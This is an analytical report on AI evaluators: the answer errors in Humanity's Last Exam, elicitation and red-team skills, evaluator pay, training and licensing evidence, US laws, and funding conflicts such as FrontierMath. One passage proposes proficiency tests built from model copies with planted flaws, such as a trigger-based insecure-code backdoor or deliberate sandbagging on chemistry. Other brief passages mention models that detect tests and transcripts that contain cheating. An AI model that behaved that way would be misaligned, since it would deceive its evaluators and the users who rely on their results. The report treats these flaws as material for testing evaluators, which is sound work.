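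In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. It concluded that about 29% of these questions had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organizers had not required a full accuracy check.

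If all of those answers were plainly wrong, someone who knew the correct answer to every question would score only 71%. The real loss is probably smaller, since "misleading" also covers milder faults. The figure excludes mathematics, which makes up 41% of the exam. Errors in the answers did little visible harm at first, because the models the organizers tested before release scored below 10%. The errors matter more as models improve, because they limit the score a model can get by answering correctly.

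The reviewers had relevant degrees, so credentials did not prevent the errors. They also had little time. At an hour per review, checking 13,000 questions would have taken 13,000 to 39,000 hours, or roughly 7 to 20 years of full-time work for one person. The re-check does not prove that haste caused the errors. Testing that would require a second group of reviewers to work slowly through the same questions.

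The rule that models had to fail probably made the problem worse. A model that answers correctly will appear to fail if the contributor's own answer is wrong, so questions with wrong answers nearly always pass the filter. If such questions make up a fraction $w$ of all attempts, and a fraction $r$ of all attempts pass, their share of the questions that reach reviewers is about

$$\frac{w}{r}$$

Here $r$, the share of attempts that reached reviewers, was about 13,000/70,000, or 19%. If just 5% of attempts had wrong answer keys, those would make up about 27% of what the reviewers saw. This is a rough illustration, since contributors may have revised questions and tried again. A test designed to defeat models needs unusually careful experts because the harder a question is for models, the more likely it is to be faulty.

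*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later re-checked the whole exam. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation, several leading models tried each question eight times, and in-house experts weighed all the evidence. They accepted 668 questions (27%) without changes. For questions that looked faulty but repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and the in-house experts settled on a final version, which added another 1,143 questions (46%). The remaining 689 (28%) are still uncertain, and each is labelled with the kind of specialist who could resolve it. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can check answers reliably.

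A question could fall short because of its wording, or because reviewers merely suspected an ambiguity, so 73% is not the share of questions with wrong answers. The effect on scores is a better guide to how many questions were faulty. The average accuracy of eight leading models rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on the revised exam, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had contained an error. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the faulty ones made up between 18% and 33% of the questions compared, a range that includes FutureHouse's 29%.

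This result warrants caution because Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and used models' answers as evidence when deciding which questions were wrong. If that evidence led the experts to favor answers that models tend to give, scores would rise whether or not the new answers were correct. The experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

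Even so, the effect is large. Correcting the questions increased scores nearly as much as AISI's far larger token budget did on the same exam. An evaluator with unlimited computing power but no chemists would not have known the questions needed correcting.

### Engineering skill in elicitation

Elicitation used to require little more than a well-written question. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user would. An evaluator of agents has to build a working environment, with tools that run, error messages the model can read, and a way for it to track what it has already tried. If a program freezes and the model gives up, an experienced engineer will suspect the program, but a less experienced one may record the result as the model's failure.

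One practitioner whom Groves and colleagues interviewed estimated that the methods for evaluating agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that experience in this field goes out of date quickly. Prompt design also emerged from the interviews as a separate skill, because changing a spelling or using a synonym can noticeably alter a model's answer.

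Such choices can change a result substantially. In the earlier examples, LLaMA 65B's two published scores differed by 15 points, AISI gained 19 points by splitting one long attempt into ten short ones, and METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose 28% when METR excluded faulty tasks.

These results show how large an evaluator's mistakes can be, but none of them compares a skilled team with an unskilled one. Good engineers presumably make fewer of these mistakes. To measure the effect of skill directly, researchers could give several teams of differing skill the same model, tasks, budget and deadline, and compare their scores. Readers could also use the results to judge how far to discount a low score from a team with little engineering experience.

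An auditor's engineering skill can only partly make up for a developer's lack of testing tools. Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that agents are the hardest systems to test because they can encounter so many situations. If the developer has not built a way to run repeatable tests, he says, an outside auditor can at best try red teaming, or test small components and guess how safe the whole system is.

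### Who finds failures in red teaming

Red-teaming results depend heavily on who does the testing, because red teamers have to think of their own questions, while evaluators running a benchmark all use the same ones. Who the testers are also determines how strongly a failure to find problems suggests that there are none.

If one tester in twenty would find a particular failure in the time available, a team of five testers chosen at random would have a 23% chance of including someone who would find it. Raising that chance to 90% would take 45 testers. But if the failure is a dangerous answer about drug doses that most nurses would recognize, adding one nurse could help more than adding 40 programmers. Choosing testers for their backgrounds can therefore save a small evaluator a lot of money, provided it can guess which backgrounds matter.

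The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, built Weval, a platform where academics, civil-society groups and specialists without technical training write tests of AI models. According to CIP's *Democracy and AI*, these tests consistently revealed failures in 2025 that conventional red teaming had missed, especially on cultural competence, moral reasoning and sensitive subjects, though CIP was assessing its own product. People from different backgrounds plausibly find different failures, but the non-technical testers were not necessarily better overall, since conventional red teams may have found failures that those testers missed.

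Gabriella Waters, an evaluation researcher, applies the same reasoning to accessibility. As Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Waters wants red teams to include people with disabilities, disability rights advocates and accessibility experts, and to test products in the homes, workplaces and public spaces where people use them. A programmer who simulates a blind user in an office could easily miss a problem that a blind person would encounter within minutes.

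This is a sensible case for mixed teams, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is. To measure it, researchers could have hackers, subject specialists and ordinary users attack the same model for the same number of hours, then count how many distinct failures each group found and how serious they were. They would also need to record who found each failure. An evaluator should look for talented individuals if one exceptional hacker found half of the failures, but for a mix of backgrounds if each group found failures that the others missed.

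### Statistics, social science and law

Statistics is probably the cheapest of these skills to add, because one statistician can advise on many evaluations. Bean and colleagues found that most benchmark papers compare models without any statistical test. Many of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed considered a solid grounding in data science and statistics critical. One interviewee had worked with data scientists from finance, where firms have long had to check the models they rely on for decisions, and found that their methods worked well for AI in other fields.

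A statistician can tell an evaluator whether one model really scores as more biased than another on a given test, but statistical skill alone doesn't establish whether the test measures bias. Abdu and Jacobs argue in *The Standards Metaphor* that evaluation metrics sound technical and objective but are often poorly defined stand-ins for social phenomena. The BBQ benchmark, for example, may measure reasoning more than social bias.

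Social scientists have long experience of measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as prejudice or trust. They also know how particular harms arise. One auditor told Groves and colleagues, "You cannot code for a world you don't understand." The researchers give the example of software that could affect who gets housing. A sociologist who has studied housing discrimination may know which comparisons to make, while an engineer might choose a fairness measure because it is easy to compute.

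Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and co-wrote the paper with Kalkar, describes a similar problem in Fathom's article. A car company worried that an AI navigation assistant would distract drivers. No benchmark existed for that, so Chowdhury's team had to define "distracted driving" in a way it could measure. The right test also depends on the user, since a product for adults may need quite different tests when the company markets it to teenagers.

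Studies with human participants also require skills such as recruiting, interviewing and designing experiments. The biology trial lacked statistical power because its researchers overestimated how many novices would complete the core tasks. Someone experienced in running trials with novices might have insisted on a larger pilot.

Lawyers and risk managers become important when the evaluator judges a company as well as its model. One AI auditor in the interviews said the field needs "people that can turn legal requirements into technical specifications." For instance, a law might require a developer to keep a risk at an acceptable level, but an engineer cannot test for that until someone defines "acceptable." In health care and finance, the evaluator also has to reconcile AI rules with the industry's own rules.

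Another reason some interviewees valued experience in corporate risk management is that people who have it tend to understand the difference between auditing a company and helping it prepare for an audit, and know that doing both can compromise their independence. A skilled red teamer may never have had to think about that conflict. The argument is reasonable, but the interviews did not test whether teams with risk managers judge companies more accurately.

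### What practitioners agree on

Between November 2024 and February 2025, Groves and colleagues conducted 15 interviews with auditors, technical evaluators of models, experts from standards bodies, and people who train or certify others. The interviewees broadly agreed on three kinds of expertise: technical, legal and policy, and risk management. They also agreed that hardly anyone has all three in depth, and they preferred a team of specialists to a group of generalists.

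One argument for a team with varied backgrounds is that evaluators often don't know at the start what expertise they will need. A review of a hiring tool might begin with statistics and end with a dispute about employment law, and a team made up only of statisticians might have no one who understands the dispute.

The interviewees agreed less about how to apply these skills. They named a wide range of methods and did not share a definition of "evaluation". Those from finance wanted to reserve the word "audit" for work with precise rules and consequences, while others used it loosely because clients understood it. The interviewees also thought the right skills depended on the system. A specialist in bias testing may have most of the skills needed to assess conventional hiring software, but not those needed to assess whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon.

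Specialists also have to understand one another. An engineer may not know how to turn a legal doctrine into a quantitative test, and a lawyer may not see that the engineer's test leaves out half of the doctrine. Groves and colleagues therefore treat translating between disciplines as a separate skill. They also warn that small evaluators may face pressure to hire more specialists than they can afford.

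Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026) in which respondents ranked technical expertise first among the things that make verification credible. The survey was prepared at Virginia State University for a state commission considering independent verification organizations, which are bodies licensed or designated to judge whether AI systems meet stated requirements. Kalkar and colleagues accept the respondents' rating but consider technical expertise insufficient. They want teams that can also run experiments, conduct interviews and analyze risks, and that know the setting where people will use the system. They add that some evaluations need someone from the affected community.

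These views are less independent of one another than they appear. Brown is quoted in Fathom's article and was interviewed for *Going pro?*. Chowdhury appears in the same article and co-wrote the paper with Kalkar and Waters. Waters works at the university that produced the survey. Many of these people also sell evaluations or advocate for them. Their experience is valuable, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with no such ties. It also concerns what evaluators believe they need. A survey can show that practitioners rank engineering above law, but not that hiring another engineer would improve an evaluation more than hiring a lawyer.

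Fathom, which promotes independent verification, describes the field as two communities that each have half of the necessary expertise. Auditors know how to stay independent, weigh evidence and stand behind a written opinion, while AI researchers know how models fail and how to detect those failures. Brown thinks neither group has yet engaged seriously enough with the other's work. A partnership can combine their expertise faster than retraining can.

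### Whether evaluators are too close to the labs

Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models, according to a Fortune article (2026) that argues for independent verification. Outside evaluators therefore have good reason to hire from those companies or from the same research circles. Someone who has trained large models may know where tests tend to fail, which explanations from a developer are plausible, and what else to ask for. If evaluators refused to hire such people, staff who had never worked with a comparable system might have to handle some technical questions.

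The Fortune article describes a future with more of this expertise outside the developers, and predicts that mandatory verification will attract engineers, security researchers and auditors. It also says the field does not lack technical talent, and cites METR as an example. But METR's chief executive has said that it is short of researchers. Both statements could be true if there are enough skilled people to show that outside evaluation works, but not enough to evaluate every important model.

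Researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned in September 2026 that relying on a small circle of people could create an ideological "monoculture" and weaken scrutiny. As Kalkar and colleagues summarize the warning, many evaluators and developers' employees share friends and professional networks, and often belong to "similar schools of thought" about the dangers of AI.

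A monoculture could make evaluations worse even if everyone in it were honest and competent. Suppose $n$ evaluators each estimate the same risk, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. Their average estimate is as precise as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent evaluators. With $\rho=0.5$, ten evaluators are worth fewer than two independent ones, and no number of them can be worth more than two. Nobody knows the real correlation, but the formula explains why adding evaluators with the same training and assumptions can bring little new information. It also describes only random disagreement. If everyone in the circle overestimates or underestimates the same danger, averaging their views will not correct the error at all.

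Evaluators' shared assumptions are likely to have less influence on clear results, such as a model breaking into a test network, than on which risks they investigate, how hard they look, and how they interpret ambiguous results. A group that worries mainly about scheming may study it for months and never ask whether the same model gives bad advice to people in debt.

Kalkar and colleagues compare this with forensic science, where laboratories have had to introduce safeguards because skill and good intentions did not protect examiners from bias. They have their own view of which risks deserve attention, and argue for moving independent verification beyond catastrophic risks toward everyday ones. Two of the paper's four authors work for Chowdhury's company, which would be well placed to do that work. This doesn't refute the warning, though evaluators who focus on everyday harms can form a monoculture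 too.

Brundage and colleagues would require a waiting period when someone moves between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. This reduces the risk that auditors will be lenient with former colleagues or future employers. However, a specialist's knowledge of the newest models may be out of date by the end of the wait. The waiting period would also do little about beliefs that auditors share with developers, because people don't lose those beliefs after a year away from a company.

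Mixed teams address shared beliefs more directly. A former lab researcher could run the tests while a statistician, a security auditor and a sociologist with no ties to the industry challenged the choice of questions and the conclusions. Researchers could test whether a lab background affects evaluators' judgment by giving the same transcripts and results to evaluators with and without one. Any differences in the problems they noticed or the conclusions they reached would show what an organization loses by hiring from only one group.

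### Pay

Evaluators compete with AI companies for many of the same people. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compared annual base pay for technical roles.

| Employer | Annual base pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

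The bottom of METR's pay range is higher than the top of the British institute's and nearly twice the top of the EU office's. METR's range overlaps considerably with the companies', although the company figures leave out shares, which can be worth a great deal.

The comparison is approximate. Gardhouse and colleagues took the EU figures from official pay grades and the British figures from published pay bands and job advertisements. They took the company figures from salary reports on Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, mainly for London, Dublin and Munich. METR is in California, where technical salaries are generally higher than in Europe, so location partly explains why it pays more than the public bodies.

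Despite low pay, the EU office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140. But those staff include lawyers, economists and administrators, and Gardhouse and colleagues think the office probably still has too few people with the right expertise. They also blame slow recruitment, rigid employment rules and pressure to balance staff from different member states, none of which a pay rise would fix.

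The pay gap extends to the other professions that mixed teams need. Policy and legal staff earn about $199,000 to $290,000 in the companies' European offices. At the British institute, policy staff earn $49,000 to $74,000 and legal staff $58,000 to $101,000. A public body may therefore be at an even greater disadvantage when recruiting a lawyer who understands AI than when recruiting an engineer.

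Small nonprofits compete for the same specialists with less money. Apart Research's $200,000 grant would cover one technical employee for a year at the bottom of METR's salary range. At that rate, one specialist for each of the six stages in the table at the start of this section would cost $1.2 million a year, before computing costs. Few small groups can afford that, so most have to borrow specialists, work with partners or limit themselves to questions their own staff understand.

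## Whether training and certification improve evaluators

A small evaluator that can't afford to hire a specialist can train its current staff instead. No known experiment has tested whether training makes people better at evaluating AI, so the best evidence comes from restaurant inspectors, factory auditors and accountants. In those jobs, practice on real cases and feedback from colleagues seem to help. The evidence that degrees and licenses help is much weaker.

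### A randomized trial with restaurant inspectors

*Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), by Daniel E. Ho of Stanford Law School, reports a trial in which the health department for Seattle and King County, Washington, randomly assigned half of its food safety inspectors to a peer review program. For 16 weeks, each of these inspectors spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. The pair took turns conducting inspections, scored violations separately, and then discussed where they differed. The organizers used the results to find the rules that confused people most, and covered those rules in weekly sessions and written guidance.

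Two inspectors looking at identical conditions disagreed about 60% of the time. Ho then compared the peer-review group with the other inspectors on more than 28,000 inspections they carried out independently. Peer review raised the number of violations inspectors detected and scored by 17% to 19% and appeared to reduce the differences between inspectors. The county has since made peer review standard practice.

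The department assigned inspectors at random, so the gain can't be due to keener inspectors volunteering. It also didn't depend on a colleague being present in the kitchen. The trial tested peer review and training together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The higher count also doesn't necessarily mean that inspections became more accurate, since some of the extra violations may have been trivial.

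Inconsistency on this scale is common. Ho cites a study of forty nuclear safety inspectors whose detection rates ranged from under 10% to over 60%. In New York, where the city assigned restaurant inspectors at random, some inspectors gave an average of 15 penalty points and others an average of 50, when 28 points was a failing score. Whatever training these working professionals had received had not made their judgments consistent.

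Ho and Sherman (2017), in *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, reviewed research on how to improve officials' decisions. They found virtually no systematic evidence on training before people start a job. They knew of only one randomized trial of peer review in a government agency, which was run in a county that has since run another. *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* (2021) describes the later trial.

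Training for people already in a job has a better record, though the gains are often modest. In one experiment, researchers randomly enrolled Indian police officers in skills courses lasting a few days, and crime victims became more satisfied with the police. Studies of continuing education for doctors found small improvements in their performance and in patients' health. The courses worked best when they were longer and interactive, used several teaching methods, and took small groups of doctors from a single discipline. One review of this research found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, so the true gains may be even smaller. Courses for teachers often made no measurable difference to students' results.

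### Courses, experience and degrees

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried them out between 2004 and 2009, mostly for brands checking whether their suppliers were breaking rules on matters such as child labor, pay and fire safety. The average audit reported 6.5 violations. The researchers compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not distort the results.

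Better-trained teams reported more violations. The company's courses taught skills such as detecting manipulated payroll records. Each additional course taken by a team's most highly trained member was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, or about one more for every seven courses.

Experience helped too, but with diminishing returns. If $t$ is the number of years that the team's longest-serving member had worked for the company, the expected number of violations was proportional to

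$$e^{0.07t-0.004t^2}$$

These rounded coefficients imply that a team whose veteran had five years' service would report about 20% more violations than one whose veteran had one year, and that the gains would stop after about nine years.

Short and colleagues found no such link for formal qualifications. Teams that included someone with a graduate degree did not report significantly more violations, and neither did teams with more training in the rules of a particular certification scheme. The study could have missed a benefit from degrees, because nearly all the auditors had a bachelor's degree and 87% of the teams had no member with a master's.

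Compared with all-male audit teams, mixed-gender teams reported 7% more violations and all-female teams reported about 6% more. Auditors told the researchers that most factory workers were women, who spoke more openly to female auditors.

These results are associations rather than experimental findings. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it was probably not sending its best-trained auditors to the worst factories. But diligent auditors may take more courses, and the effects of their diligence would then be mistaken for effects of training.

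Aobdia, Choudhary and Newberger (2024), in *The Economics of Audit Production*, used confidential data on financial audits of public companies and found that audits were more effective when managers and other senior team members had more experience and spent more time on the work. They found no such link for the lead partner's time and experience. If AI evaluation is similar, a well-known director can't make up for a lack of experience among the people who run the tests and read the transcripts.

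Specialist knowledge may matter only when the work is hard. *Heterogeneity in Expertise in a Credence Goods Setting*, a study of audit partners, found that companies were less likely to have to correct their published accounts if their audit partner specialized in their industry, but only when the audit was difficult. This suggests that an evaluator with one biologist should assign that person to the laboratory tasks and leave the simple quizzes to others.

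Familiarity with a client can help or hurt an audit. *The Economics of Audit Production* links expertise about the client to more effective audits and higher fees. Yet Short and colleagues found that factory audits yielded 4% fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the same factory before. Both findings could be right because an auditor who knows a company will understand its records sooner but may keep looking in the same places or become friendly with the managers. They counted a team as returning even if only one member had been there before, so pairing a returning auditor with newcomers may not solve the problem.

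### What carries over to AI

Peer review should transfer to AI fairly easily, because it needs no agreed curriculum. Two evaluators could separately read the same 50 transcripts of failed runs and label each as a refusal, a broken tool or a real lack of ability. They would then discuss any labels that differed and write down a rule for next time. At ten minutes per transcript, the reading would take them about 17 hours combined. The expert reviewers who judged published benchmarks for Bean and colleagues agreed only moderately with one another, so AI evaluators probably have room to improve.

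The size of the gain may be very different for AI evaluators than for restaurant inspectors. A restaurant inspector works from a written health code and visits many kitchens, so a lesson from one week is useful the next. AI evaluators have no equivalent code and may finish only a few large evaluations a year, so they get less feedback.

AI evaluators' methods also go out of date faster than factory auditors' do. An evaluator who learned before late 2025 to stop each hacking attempt after a few million tokens would now badly underestimate the newest models. Factory auditors seem to have kept improving for about nine years, but an AI evaluator with nine years' experience would have started in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Courses probably suit skills that change slowly, such as statistics and experimental design, while elicitation needs regular practice on current models.

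Many practitioners want mixed teams, but the medical finding about single-discipline groups suggests that biologists and security engineers who work together on an evaluation may still learn better in separate courses.

### How AI evaluators learn the work now

AI evaluation has no standard course of study. *International Programme on AI Evaluations*, an organizer's announcement, describes one of the few courses devoted to the subject. The organizers planned about 20 hours a week of online teaching from February to April 2026, then a week in Valencia, Spain, in May. They wanted graduate students and people who might hold decision-making positions, including technical researchers on AI safety teams. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, provided funding.

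The course had 40 places and was to end with small teams designing and carrying out an original evaluation under expert mentors. Such a project is closer than lectures to the practice and feedback that helped restaurant inspectors. The organizers hope the course will lead to the first master's degree in the subject.

Other people come to evaluation through doctoral research or fellowships. In Safe and Trusted AI's *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation*, a doctoral student describes a fellowship that included red-teaming exercises and governance workshops, and says it improved their research skills. New staff at evaluation organizations presumably learn a lot from experienced colleagues, but outsiders can't easily judge how good that training is.

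No known study has measured whether any of these routes leads to better evaluations. The student's account is encouraging, but people often enjoy a course without getting better at their work. A course with more qualified applicants than places could find out by choosing among them at random, then giving everyone the same evaluation task a few months later. With 40 people in each group, the smallest difference it could reliably detect would be

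$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{40}}\approx 0.63$$

standard deviations of the scores. That is a large effect for a course, and the gains in medical education were small. Pooling three years of the course would reduce the figure to about 0.36.

### Testing evaluators on cases with known answers

Such a trial would need a reliable way to score evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories take. They want accredited bodies to run the tests under ISO/IEC 17043, an existing international standard for the competence and impartiality of organizations that run such schemes.

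For AI, the organizers could start with several copies of a model whose weights are public. They might train one copy to write insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain company, train another to deliberately do badly on chemistry questions, and leave others unchanged. Every evaluator would get the same access, computing budget and deadline, but would not know which copies the organizers had altered. Each would report what it had found, how confident it was, and what it could not rule out.

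The organizers would then count the planted problems each evaluator found and the false alarms it raised about unchanged copies. Without unchanged copies, an evaluator could get full marks by calling every model dangerous. The organizers could also check whether evaluators who claimed to be 90% sure were right about 90% of the time.

A fair test needs many cases. Suppose evaluators have to say whether each copy has a planted problem, and half of the copies do. With ten copies and a pass mark of nine, a guesser would pass about 1% of the time, but an evaluator who was right about 80% of copies would pass only 38% of the time. With 40 copies and a pass mark of 27, the guesser would pass 2% of the time and the good evaluator 98%. But if two people spent a week on each copy, the larger test would take 80 person-weeks, or about a year and a half of one person's work. Small nonprofits could not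 afford that without outside funding.

Kalkar and colleagues also suggest hiding test cases in routine work where possible, to find out whether people perform as well when they don't know they are being tested. A whole evaluation would be difficult to disguise as routine work, because a team that has spent weeks negotiating access with a developer knows whose model it is testing. Parts of the job would be easier to test this way. A manager could mix transcripts known to contain cheating into the hundreds that staff review and count how many they catch, which would take little extra work.

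Even a good score would be limited evidence of how well a team would do in other evaluations. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises during ordinary training, and a team that does well on small public models may struggle with a frontier model that detects signs of a test. The score would also apply to a particular team using particular software, so it might no longer be accurate after the team's best engineer left.

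A skilled evaluator can still use a bad test. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want separate studies of whether the methods themselves are valid.

### Certificates and licenses

An exam is much cheaper than a proficiency test. Kalkar and colleagues propose a credential called "Certified Evaluation Professional", modeled on the AI governance certificate of the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Holders would have to renew it periodically, just as one of the association's privacy certificates must be renewed every two years. Specialists could earn versions for particular industries or regions.

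An exam can test whether someone understands confidence intervals or the rules on conflicts of interest, but it is less useful for testing practical skills. A candidate might define elicitation correctly and still fail to notice that a frozen program, rather than the model, caused a bad result. Even renewing certification every two years may be too slow for skills that change as fast as elicitation.

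Research on other professions gives little reason to expect licensing to make evaluators much better. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, reviewed evidence on audits across many industries. Several studies found that tightening or loosening license requirements had no meaningful effect on the quality of accountants, and another found that stricter licensing of dentists did not improve patients' average outcomes. Studies of teachers gave mixed results. Licensing also tends to reduce the supply of services, which would be a serious problem in a field that already has too few evaluators.

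Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation, which a nongovernmental body typically handles. In their survey, every third-party audit scheme in which companies chose and paid their own auditors used accreditation. This shows that accreditation is common, but not that it improves audits.

This review reports stronger evidence for inspecting auditors' finished work. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit public companies, and one study found that its inspections improved quality by prompting weaker auditors to leave the market. Clear standards can also help. A Belgian reform that made audit standards more rule-based reduced errors, although other research suggests that very detailed rules encourage auditors to follow a checklist instead of using their judgment. Daniel Ho, an author of this review, also ran the Seattle trial and co-wrote the other review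 with Sherman, so these are not three independent endorsements of peer review.

### What the law asks of evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues report that neither the criteria nor the institutions needed to certify AI evaluators exist yet. Legislators have still begun writing laws that depend on evaluators' competence. The table draws on their summary of US measures as of October 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it asks of evaluators | Who decides whether they qualify |
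|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | "Expertise, independence, and documented methods" | State Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Passed September 2026 | Registration with the state by 2029 | The same agency keeps the register |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Competence and financial independence from frontier companies | Not specified |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Expert leadership, for up to five organizations in a pilot | Department of Consumer Protection |
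| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Independence and sufficiently rigorous methods | State attorney general |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | A federal license | Department of Commerce |

California's SB 813 creates an official status for independent verification organizations but doesn't require developers to use one. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. But it has not named a body to decide which auditors are competent, so developers may have to be the first to judge the competence of their own auditors. California's register of auditors should at least make it easier to see who is doing this work, though being listed doesn't show that an auditor does it well.

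For now, frontier developers choose their own evaluators. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers and the Trump administration have endorsed this arrangement in a voluntary accord. Because there is no accepted certificate, developers have to rely on evidence such as an evaluator's reputation and past work.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest that regulators start with what they can already check: technical expertise, knowledge of the relevant industry, and written quality-control procedures. Approval would cover only defined kinds of work, so an organization approved to assess AI tutors could not automatically assess hacking ability. An oversight body would then examine some finished evaluations, chosen at random or because they were important or had drawn a credible complaint. If the evidence did not support a conclusion, the evaluator would have to redo the analysis or run more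 tests at its own expense.

Ohio's bill also deals with aging methods. The state could revoke an organization's license if its methods became obsolete.

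## How the source of money affects findings

A well-trained, licensed evaluator can still have a financial reason to go easy on a client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. No known experiment has varied how AI evaluators are paid, so the evidence about them comes from their own statements, a few contract terms that became public, and a small study of African projects.

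### An experiment with pollution auditors

Heavily polluting factories in Gujarat must submit an environmental audit every year, and each factory normally hires and pays its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, randomly putting about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years.

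Under those rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

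Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the factories that were under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as meeting the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% over it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Factories under the new rules, mainly the dirtiest ones, also reduced their pollution.

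The auditors already had the skills to do better. They needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and the new rules. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules and found that those under the new rules were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance.

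However, the source of the money can't explain all of the improvement, because the researchers changed several things together, including the amount paid. Factories under the old rules paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. Some auditors had probably reported readings they never took. A budget that covered the work may therefore explain part of the improvement.

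The evidence on two of the other changes is weaker. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. Audit firms also seemed to report more accurately on their clients under the old rules after one of those clients had been re-checked. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforced one another. For example, with re-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to seem lenient, because factories could choose whom to hire.

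A simple model shows how the parts fit together. Suppose an unfavorable report would lower an evaluator's chance of keeping a relationship by $\Delta$, and the relationship is worth $V$. Re-checks expose a softened report with probability $p$, and exposure costs the evaluator $D$. An evaluator who cared only about money would soften the report if

$$\Delta V>pD$$

If future work is worth $2 million to an evaluator and an unfavorable report makes losing it 30 percentage points more likely, softening the report is worth $600,000. With a 20% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed $3 million to deter it. Assigning evaluators centrally reduces the incentive to soften reports by bringing $\Delta$, the added chance of losing future work, close to zero.

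Real evaluators care about more than money, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators invent results as some of Gujarat's auditors apparently did. But AI evaluators have more room than those auditors had to slant a result without lying. They can spend less time on elicitation, choose an easier question or word a conclusion gently. A second team can re-measure a chimney's emissions, but it can't easily find out how capable a model would have looked after another month of work.

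### What each kind of money can change

The table sets out the likely effects of five sources of money. Most are inferences from incentives, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Source | Questions it favors | What keeps the team going | Pressure on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' fees | What the client wants to know | Repeat business | Contract terms and fear of losing the client |
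| Free model credits | What the provider's service allows | The provider's continued goodwill | Fear of losing the credits |
| Philanthropy | Risks that donors worry about | New grants | Donors' views and interests |
| Public money | What an agency needs to know | Budgets and contracts | Secrecy on sensitive subjects |
| Investors | What can become a product | Sales or further investment | Fear of offending customers |

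The evidence on fees is strongest in finance. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first refused a top rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

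In AI, the best-documented case of developer funding is FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI also has the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch withheld. Epoch may test any company's model and publish the results. But it can't share the problems without OpenAI's written permission, so other groups can't repeat the test unless OpenAI agrees.

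The contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly naming it as the sponsor. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement, and Epoch has acknowledged that it should have been more open with them. In a statement quoted in the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems.

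The 50 held-back problems provide some protection. If a model had learned the other 250 solutions, it should do worse on these 50. But a difference between the two sets has to be large to stand out from chance. For a model that solves about half the problems, and assuming the sets are equally hard, the smallest gap that the comparison can reliably detect is

$$2.8\sqrt{0.25\left(\frac{1}{250}+\frac{1}{50}\right)}\approx 0.22$$

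or 22 percentage points. A smaller advantage from seeing the solutions could easily go unnoticed.

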